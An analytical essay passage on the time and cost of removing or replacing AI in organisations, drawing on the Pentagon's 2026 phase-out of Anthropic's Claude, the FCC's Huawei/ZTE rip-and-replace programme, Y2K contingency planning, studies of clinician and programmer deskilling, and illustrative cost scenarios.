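The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a security risk and called the department's actions retaliatory, as Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one,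 finding it reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The phase-out began on 27 February, when President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. The formal designation followed in the first week of March.

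On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline. The Taiwanese site TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported this from an internal memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

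On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

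The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) relayed the report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* and added that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that deadline because Claude was in too many systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, although early October is only about five weeks after the end of August.

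Claude had been on classified networks for less than a year and a half when Trump ordered its removal. The Pentagon took a little over seven months from the order to replace it, roughly half as long as Claude had been in use.

### Why was it slow?

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and put in another. Rebuilding what people had attached to the model was harder. Maven contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (chains of automated tasks), many of them built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A March Reuters report, carried by Air Force Times, quotes a source who expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of Maven's software.

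A prompt is harder to move than ordinary code because its effect depends on the model. Instructions that produced a reliable summary with Claude may lead another model to leave something out, so someone has to retest them all. Pentagon developers had also built agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, to sift very large amounts of data. They told Reuters they would lose these agents if they had to switch.

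Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described shallower use. In her account, Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software, appeared only in certain parts of the classified networks, and could not trigger real-world actions. Both accounts may be accurate for different offices. If Kahn's description fits most of them, the Pentagon faced a fairly easy removal, and an organisation whose AI agents act without human approval should expect more trouble.

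Replacement systems also had to pass security reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved about 90 percent of its classified work in six and a half months, so either Saunders's estimate was too high for most systems or the department hurried the reviews. An organisation that cuts testing finishes sooner but finds more faults after the system is in use. Testing was also a large part of Y2K remediation, where GAO expected it to take more than half the money.

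Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were dragging out the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would have added to the work of replacing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle within the six months. Many users also thought Claude was better than its rivals. One contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

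There was some reason to wait. In early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had been having "productive conversations" with the Pentagon (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 2 September, with the phase-out nearly over, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). Even after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

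A government that orders an unwinding can reverse the order, and people who like the technology will wait to see whether it does. Y2K teams never had this problem because their deadline couldn't move. Contractors had to choose between switching completely and keeping a quick way back to Claude in case the Pentagon reinstated it. Keeping a way back is sensible for a single firm, but if many firms do it, the unwinding takes longer and parts of the old system stay in place.

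The Pentagon also ordered the contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Claude, and to begin winding down their use. In July, more than four months after Trump's order, the research laboratory was still telling its contractors to search their systems. They were looking for one company's products, sold under known names, which should be about the easiest search for AI.

In some cases staff went back to older methods. One official told Reuters that people were now querying large sets of data by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, work that Claude used to do. This was removal in the strict sense, since the work returned to people and simpler software. They could probably manage it because they had done without Claude until recently. The official considered the shift wasteful but did not say how much longer the queries took or whether the answers were as good.

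### Did the change go well?

Michael said in September that the move had "been great", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He also said that, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

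Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to call the result a success. The people who complained in March were also biased, since some were losing a tool they preferred, and many of their complaints were predictions. They also disagreed with him about the models. A contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which would matter more than speed in intelligence work. Without error rates or timings from before and after the change, the dates are the best evidence available, and they partly support Michael. The Pentagon finished about five weeks late, but one contractor had expected the job to take a year or more.

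Michael's progress figures need some caution, just as agencies' own reports did during Y2K. He said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but gave no date. His 90 percent was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. It also covered only the classified work, so it doesn't measure the contractors' progress on their own systems.

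A change of model can also cause mistakes that would not show up in progress figures. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The nurse in the Sheffield case relied on the same kind of familiarity, and experienced users lose some of it when the model changes.

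### Huawei and ZTE

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, wanted Huawei and ZTE equipment out of the country's networks because it feared the Chinese government could use it for spying and sabotage. Under a 2019 law, the FCC pays companies to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment through a programme usually called "rip and replace".

The first estimate of the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment was far too low. In September 2020 the FCC published estimates from 52 carriers totaling $1.837 billion, of which about $1.62 billion qualified for reimbursement, according to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020). Congress provided $1.9 billion, enough to cover that total. But the FCC later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement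 Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was 2.7 times the carriers' first figure, and nearly 30 percent of what the whole federal government spent on Y2K in today's money. Some of the increase probably came from wider participation, since the FCC approved 126 applications from smaller companies alone, compared with the 52 carriers in the first estimate.

The FCC had too little money and could at first offer companies only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with the proceeds of an auction of radio frequencies.

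Most companies received the first of the new money on 8 May 2025 and had one year to finish. By 15 June 2026, five weeks after the deadline, they had certified only 53 of the 126 projects (42 percent) as complete. The pace had picked up since December 2025, when the figure was 13 projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The federal Y2K figures had also jumped late.

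Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that the FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June, each of three to six months. The work was still going on when the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026), issued on 27 August, told companies that their next progress reports were due on 28 September. Level 3 Communications, which the FCC had originally turned down for lack of money, has until 27 May 2027. If it needs all that time, the programme will have lasted more than six and a half years from the first estimate.

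By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, which is 30 percent of the estimated $4.98 billion cost and less than the carriers' first figure. Carriers file claims after doing the work, so the total will rise, but it is not yet clear whether it will reach the estimate.

Lack of money explains much of the delay up to 2025. Since then companies have mostly struggled with physical work. In their latest progress reports, about 35 percent had trouble getting replacement equipment, double the share six months earlier. About 15 percent were short of workers, a similar share had lost time to bad weather, and about 11 percent had problems with permits or access to sites. Companies complained of long waits, higher prices and more competition for the same goods, as one would expect when many buyers have to meet one deadline.

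The Pentagon's seven months are a better guide than the telecom programme to how quickly an AI model could be replaced, because weather and permits rarely delay a change of software. But the telecom programme better shows what happens when the organisations doing the work can't pay for it. The Pentagon could pay for its own transition, while small telephone companies had to wait for money from Congress. A hospital or school district ordered to replace its AI would be in much the same position as those companies.

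### What if the order had been to stop using AI?

Both orders required people to change suppliers, not to give up the technology. Hegseth told Anthropic to hand its work to another provider, and the FCC pays for new equipment as well as for removing the old. The time and money both cases took therefore went toward changing suppliers.

The Pentagon ended its reliance on Anthropic, but its reliance on AI overall was probably rising. Its general portal offered three companies' models by the end of August, and 정 reports that the use of OpenAI's tools had been growing inside the military. At the September conference where Michael spoke, another official told Vincent of an order that staff put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

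These figures are only a lower bound for removal when the work has to continue at the same pace. An organisation giving up AI would still have to find every system that used it, disconnect each one and test what was left. It would then need enough people with the skills and records to do the work properly. The Pentagon avoided nearly all of that staffing burden because it switched to other companies' models.

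The size of the second cost is hard to judge, but one official at the conference said that with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, rather than the loss of Claude. This is one enthusiast's estimate, and few tasks can have so large a gap. But an office that had come to depend on a twelvefold gain in speed would need twelve times the staff hours to produce the same work without it.

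Removing a technology can be quicker than replacing it where people still know how to do the task without it, or where nobody really needs the task done. The staff who went back to Excel worked more slowly, but they could keep working without waiting 12 to 18 months for a security review because the Pentagon already used Excel. How many tasks could go back this way would depend on how long people had relied on the AI, and Pentagon staff had not relied on it for long.

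The old technology also stayed in service during both replacements. American forces went on using Claude in operations in Iran after the government had labelled its maker a security risk, and telephone companies kept running Huawei and ZTE equipment for years while they waited for money and parts. Both times the government accepted a risk it had identified in order to avoid a gap in service. That choice would be much harder to defend if an AI model were being removed because it had started to do harm.

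## Can people take the work back?

An organisation that had to switch off a harmful AI model immediately would have to fall back on people and simpler software. Y2K planners prepared for a similar emergency because they could not be sure their repairs would work. In August 1998 GAO published a guide to contingency planning, or how an agency would keep going if its computers failed.

### What a Y2K plan contained

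GAO wanted agencies to plan around their work rather than their computers. An agency listed its core processes, such as paying benefits, and assumed it had lost every mission-critical system. For each process, it set the lowest acceptable level of service and a deadline for restoring it. It then compared possible fallbacks by effectiveness, setup time and cost. The finished plan described the staff, resources, procedures and timetable for the chosen fallback.

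Each plan also needed a trigger for managers to put it into effect. Planners set the trigger date by counting back from the end of 1999. If a fallback would take eight months to set up and test, the agency had to start by about 30 April 1999, when it might still be repairing the main system.

GAO called manual work undesirable as a fallback because an agency would normally have to hire and train extra people to do it. Many employees in 1998 probably still remembered the manual procedure, but GAO evidently thought there were too few of them to handle the volume.

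Some plans got round this by allowing mistakes temporarily. If a college's registration system failed in January, the Department of Education would let the college credit student aid using its autumn 1999 enrolment records. Once the system worked again, the college would return any money credited to ineligible students. This was an easy and sensible fallback, but it only suits work whose errors can be corrected later.

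GAO also told agencies to rehearse the manual work, checking that it met an acceptable standard and that staff could keep track of the transactions they handled by hand. Agencies were slow to start planning, and in March 1998 several still intended to write a plan only if their repairs fell behind schedule.

By late October 1999, 20 of the 23 agency plans that GAO had analysed described how the agency would check the plan, using methods from desktop exercises to simulations. But only 5 of the 58 regional offices that handled veterans' benefits had finished testing their plans, with nine weeks left before 2000. Veterans' hospitals had all held emergency power drills, but they had not tested what they would do if water or gas ran short. A contractor compared state plans for unemployment benefits with the Department of Labor's requirements and rated 23 of them low or very low and 9 high.

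### Plans in use

The fallbacks mostly worked in January 2000. GAO reported that on 3 January a bank found it could not receive electronic payments from six Medicare contractors. The contractors copied the transactions onto diskettes and sent them by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January. At least $50 million reached hospitals and other providers a day late.

In Florida and Kentucky, automated telephone systems rejected some claims for unemployment benefit. The claimants already had paper forms and posted them instead. About 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky had to do this, and both states had fixed the fault by 7 January.

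Guam also reported success in processing welfare cases manually, but GAO's account gives no figures for errors or delays. Even with such figures, short periods of manual work that staff still knew how to do would be weak evidence that people could take back work a machine has done for twenty years.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills through using AI comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided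 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this fall, about one patient in 17 had an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

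AI may not have been the cause. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

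The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 percent, below the 28.4 percent that doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although the difference could be chance. If it is not, either the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would also explain part of the fall in unaided detection, but that fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

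Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because it relies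 on the doctor's estimate of size rather than laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate of roughly 23 to 31 percent, and the bottom of that range would be a fall almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it.

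The results for the inexperienced doctors are even harder to interpret. Their last examinations came about 17 months after their first on average, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same period.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but nobody measured how well the Norwegian doctors worked unaided during the AI phase, so they may have had no loss to recover from. If the suggestion is right, people would look less capable on an occasional day without AI than they would be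 after it was removed completely.

### Outages and Italy's ban

Studies of programmers have far larger samples but cover shorter interruptions. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Economists compared the activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper that reported the most dramatic result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000 and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after. It found no systematic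 change in experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent, with the largest effect on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky had found the opposite for beginners. Both could be right if beginners initially gained from not having to fix ChatGPT's mistakes and later met problems they couldn't solve alone, but neither team tested this.

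The ban was also a mild test of working without AI, because Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, and could reach ChatGPT through software that hid their location. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few programmers had probably forgotten how to work without it. People who have worked with AI for years could lose much more of that ability.

Investors expected the ban to hurt firms that were more exposed to generative AI. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the most exposed Italian firms did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect what investors expected, but they don't show how much work the firms failed to do.

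During ChatGPT outages, people trade fewer shares. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compared five-minute periods and found that private investors' trading volume was 5.6 percent lower while the service was down. Singapore Management University reports that Professor Lin's team found a drop of about 10 percent. Some of these investors may have been unable to analyse the news themselves, but others probably preferred to wait, which does little harm if the service will be back in an hour or two.

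A much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what people do in the meantime. Ten frequent users in South Korea worked without language models for four days and kept diaries. They often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some accepted lower standards, and others postponed work until the study ended. Participants were reluctant to ask others for help because they feared being a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the model.

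Oh and colleagues chose participants who depended heavily on these tools, and six of the ten were students, so the reactions may not be typical. The study also had no comparison group. But the reluctance to ask for help still matters, because a plan to return work to people relies on colleagues helping one another.

### The cost when skills are intact

People may do worse without AI even if they have forgotten nothing, because the AI itself improved the results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which almost 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without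 cancer.

A clinic that went back to working without AI would therefore miss about seven more of every hundred cancers at screening, even if its radiologists were as good as ever. It would also need more of their time, because the AI had selected some X-rays for one radiologist to read instead of two. The effect on women's health is less certain. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

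Some of the gap in detection might come from lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in colonoscopy trials, doctors in the group without AI may perform worse than usual because they use AI with other patients. If that happened in Sweden, the trial there overstates how much AI helps a radiologist who has never used it.

Hospitals have also suddenly lost their computers to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's systems and demand payment. Staff then have to work on paper. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched attacks on American hospitals with Medicare records. In the first week, the hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer Medicare patients, and numbers recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, compared with the usual 3. Ambulances taking the easier cases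 elsewhere can't explain this increase, because these patients had arrived before the attack.

An attack on one hospital also affects its neighbours. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a nearby hospital group. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by about a third, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. A hospital's fallback capacity evidently includes nearby hospitals. If every hospital in a region had to give up the same AI at once, none could rely on its neighbours in this way.

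A ransomware attack is a harsher test than removing AI would usually be. It comes without warning and can cut staff off from patients' records and test results, not just one tool. A hospital that planned to remove an AI model could keep its other computers and train staff beforehand. The attack would be most comparable to a hospital having to shut down overnight an AI system that had come to run most of its routine work.

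### Skills present, faded or never learned

How quickly people can take work back depends mainly on whether they have done it before. If they still have the skill, they can restart within hours or days, as the Medicare contractors did in 2000 and Pentagon staff did when they returned to Excel. Their main problem is volume, because work that takes longer by hand needs more people, and a backlog grows until those people arrive.

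There is much less evidence about skills that have faded. The Polish study, taken at face value, implies that unaided performance can drop within three months. In Norway, the experienced doctors were performing normally by their final examinations, on average about four months after their examinations with AI. It is therefore a reasonable guess that people with decades of practice would recover within weeks or months. But these doctors had never stopped doing colonoscopies. The AI only marked places on the screen, while they handled the instrument and made the decisions. Someone who had handed over a whole task for ten years would probably need longer, and none of these studies measured how much longer.

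If nobody ever learned the skill, the organisation has to train people from the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need to perform 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. Trainees also need teachers. Once the last people who could do a task have retired, their successors have to reconstruct it from whatever records remain, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

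Some people may already be in this position. An undergraduate in the Korean study said she would not have taken part during a week with a coding assignment. She had never done one without ChatGPT and did not really want to learn how.

AI might also help people acquire skills. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers' "skill acquisition" fell by 8.4 percent during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. But the researchers measured skill acquisition by the new programming languages developers used, and a developer can use a language through ChatGPT without learning to write it.

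An organisation can lose its fallback capacity without changing any software, because staff forget how to do the work by hand, leave or retire. Many offices in 1999 still had staff who had worked there before the computers arrived. Twenty years later, the same contingency plan for the same system might have failed because those people were gone or had forgotten the work.

### Does it matter if people forget?

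Most people never need many of the skills that machines have replaced. Few drivers could look after a horse, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn in case cars disappear. Keeping up an old skill also takes time that people could spend on something more useful. A computer science student in the Korean study said learning to code was not worth the investment for her because she was a researcher and did not expect to ever have to program without a model's help.

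This is a good reply to the idea that everybody should keep practising everything. A society needs only some people who can do a given task by hand, and for many tasks it needs none. But the student's choice is sensible only if she is right that a model will always be available. Drivers can forget about horses because they can replace a broken car with another, but such substitution does not help if society has to give up the whole technology.

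The Sheffield case showed that people also need some skills while the machine is still running. Required drills might preserve an emergency procedure, but the nurse's sense that something was wrong came from seeing results week after week.

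## How long would unwinding take, and what would it cost?

Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of removing AI from thousands of tasks at once, so any total has to be calculated from its components. The estimate here is an illustration rather than a forecast, because most of its inputs are assumptions. The totals are less informative than how much they change when an assumption changes.

### What goes into the bill

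Suppose a large government department has 10,000 functions that depend on AI. A function here means a single task, such as sorting loan applications or summarising benefit files. The cost of unwinding is then:

cost = number of functions × (finding + replacing + testing) + retraining + lost output

Finding means working out where AI does part of the job. Replacing means substituting another model, simpler software or a person. Lost output is the work that staff do late, badly or not at all after the AI is removed.

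Y2K remediation is good evidence about the work of finding, replacing and testing systems. It is almost no help in estimating lost output, because the computers kept running while programmers repaired them, and everyone else carried on with the same jobs.

Consultants in the 1990s priced Y2K work by the line of code. Gartner's rate was $1.10 a line, according to *The Year 2000 Problem* (Smith, Müller and Tilley, 1997), a guide for managers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The research organisation MITRE estimated that military systems would cost between $1.02 a line for the simplest logistics software and $8.52 for the hardest radar software.

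In *What Will The Year 2000 Fix Cost Me?*, Putnam and Myers simulated Y2K repairs at a medium-sized company with 200 systems averaging 92,000 lines of code each, about 6 percent of which programmers would have to change. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying system size and programmers' skill and pay. The average cost was $21.8 million, or about $109,000 per system (roughly $220,000 in 2026 dollars), and the total ranged from $7 million to $66 million.

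That average was about 50 percent higher than the result of a single calculation using typical values, likely because a troublesome system can cost several times the usual amount, but no system can cost less than zero. An estimate for AI that multiplies typical values will probably be too low for the same reason.

Multiplication can also produce far too high an estimate. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) ridiculed Gartner's top estimate of $600 billion worldwide, which assumed that organisations would check and rewrite every line of code they owned. They didn't, and if Koskinen's figure of $200 billion is roughly right, Gartner's estimate was about three times the actual cost.

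Individual organisations tended to underestimate their costs. In 1995 a Social Security official expected to check 30 million lines at 30 to 40 cents each, or $9 million to $12 million in total, according to Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995). By 1999 the agency expected to spend $39.5 million, although that figure may include work the earlier one didn't. The Mason Shoe Company of Wisconsin budgeted $500,000 for 3 million lines, or 17 cents a line, and Putnam and Myers thought it had probably underestimated.

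The number of functions may be the least reliable input. Smith and colleagues interviewed a specialist who offered organisations a free trial analysis of a million lines of their code. Every time, there were several orders of magnitude more problem lines than the chief information officer had guessed. AI functions are bigger and easier to notice than date fields, so the undercount should be smaller, but a department that believes it has 500 of them should budget for more.

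### How fast did earlier efforts go?

Based on GAO's figures, federal Y2K compliance rose by 78.9 percentage points in 31 months, or about 2.5 points a month. The Pentagon moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months, or about 14 points a month, which is more than five times as fast.

At the Y2K pace, a department would need 39 months to deal with all 10,000 functions. At the Pentagon's pace it would need seven.

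The gap exaggerates how much easier AI is to deal with than Y2K was. Y2K teams had to repair thousands of systems, many of them decades old, across 24 agencies, whereas the Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for less than eighteen months and only had to replace it with other models. The percentages may also measure different things. Even so, the federal agencies progressed by only about 6 percentage points a month in their fastest quarter, so the Pentagon's pace was still fast compared with Y2K.

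Neither pace says much about removal, which was rare in both efforts.

Extra money would not necessarily speed up the unwinding. Putnam and Myers describe a "minimum development time", the shortest time in which any team of a given skill has finished a project of a given size. Adding people does not shorten a project below that minimum, and making a team more skilled takes years. One company they studied finished a Y2K project in about four months by starting with 6 people and building up to nearly 20. Its programmers were unusually productive, but because it had hired so quickly, the project still cost about as much as an average one.

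### Why adoption would have to stop first

Suppose the department uses AI in 10,000 functions and can remove it from 3,000 a year, which is proportionally almost exactly the federal Y2K pace. If nobody adds new AI in the meantime, the job takes 3.3 years.

If adoption continues at 40 percent a year, the department removes AI from 3,000 functions in the first year but adds it to 4,000, so it ends the year with 11,000 that use it. In the second year it removes AI from another 3,000 but adds it to 4,400, which brings the total to 12,400.

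| Yearly growth in AI functions | Result of removing 3,000 a year |
|---|---|
| None | Finished in 3.3 years |
| 10% | Finished in 4.3 years |
| 20% | Finished in 6 years |
| 30% | Stuck at 10,000 |
| 40% | About 21,000 functions after five years |

The work eventually finishes only if growth stays below the removal rate divided by the number of functions, here 30 percent. Even below that threshold, slower growth saves a great deal of time.

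Annual growth of 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. At the Internal Revenue Service, two thirds of the AI uses active in June 2025 had started in the previous three years. That implies growth of about 44 percent a year, or less if the agency retired some older uses. Growth could slow as organisations run out of tasks to give AI, but by then they would have many more than 10,000 functions to unwind.

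Waiting prolongs the work even if the eventual freeze is complete. If the department lets adoption run for one more year before it starts, it has 14,000 functions to remove, and the extra 4,000 take another sixteen months.

The US government imposed something like a freeze for Y2K in two stages. In January 1997 it told agencies to address the problem in their contracts. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (1997) still let them buy equipment that would mishandle dates, as long as the supplier upgraded it in time and no later than the end of 1999. The final version of the rule took effect that October. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Year 2000 Compliance* (1997), a supplier whose product failed could not excuse itself by blaming someone else's faulty product or by pointing out that nobody had tested its own.

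Congress then turned this into a ban through a spending law of October 1998, which stopped agencies from using appropriated funds to buy information technology that broke the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of Information Technology* (2014) still contained the ban and listed two exceptions. An agency could still make such a purchase if a contract in force before 21 October 1998 required it, or if the agency's chief information officer decided that the agency could not function without it. Copies of these waivers went to OMB and then to Congress. This presumably discouraged officials from granting them casually.

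The ban came only fourteen months before the deadline, when agencies had already made about three fifths of their critical systems compliant. The delay did little harm, because suppliers had their own reasons to fix their products and the stock of faulty systems was not growing by 40 percent a year.

A similar ban would work quite well for changing AI suppliers. Agencies could still buy AI from other companies, much as they could still buy compliant computers in 1998. A freeze on all AI would be far harder to sustain because there would be no compliant version to buy instead. Every department that obeyed would give up something useful, so officials would have a strong reason to ask for waivers. A purchasing rule would also miss AI that arrives in software updates or on employees' own phones.

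### Three scenarios

The three scenarios below differ in the department's goal. All of them assume that each function takes ten people, each costing $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, so 10,000 functions take 100,000 people and cost $10 billion a year. Lost output is valued at the cost of hiring enough extra people to make up for it. AI adoption stops on the first day.

| | Changing supplier | Removing AI from critical functions | General removal |
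|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Finding, replacing and testing | $0.2–2.0 billion | $0.1–0.45 billion | $0.2–2.0 billion |
| Retraining | $0.04–0.4 billion | $0.04–1.0 billion | $0.2–2.5 billion |
| Lost output | $0.05–0.5 billion | $0.03–0.5 billion | $0.6–10 billion |
| Total | $0.3–2.9 billion | $0.2–2.0 billion | $1.0–14.5 billion |
| Time | 7 months to 3.3 years | 1.5 to 3 years | 3.3 to 10 years |

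**Changing supplier** means the department keeps AI in every function but moves to another company's model. The low figure is based on $20,000 a function, which might suit a program that sends simple requests to a model and does little with the answers. The high figure is based on $200,000, close to what Putnam and Myers expected a Y2K system to cost. Staff spend between a day and two weeks learning what the new model gets wrong. Their output falls by 2 percent for three months at best and by 10 percent for six months at worst. The shortest time is based on the Pentagon's pace and the longest on the federal Y2K pace.

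Testing matters most. Finding, replacing and testing make up about 70 percent of the total at both ends of the range. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) reports that the industry expected testing alone to take 50 to 60 percent of Y2K budgets. Skimping on testing would be a false economy, because Putnam and Myers expected 7 to 12 percent of Y2K corrections to introduce a new error. At that rate, changing each of 10,000 functions once would create 700 to 1,200 new errors.

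**Removing AI from critical functions.** The department picks the 500 functions where a faulty model would do the most harm and returns them to people or simpler software. It spends more on each one, between $200,000 and $900,000. The upper figure is what it cost, in today's money, to trace and test each military task in Korea. Retraining takes a month if the staff still remember the work. If nobody does, new people need about two years, but that is a guess, and a doctor would need longer.

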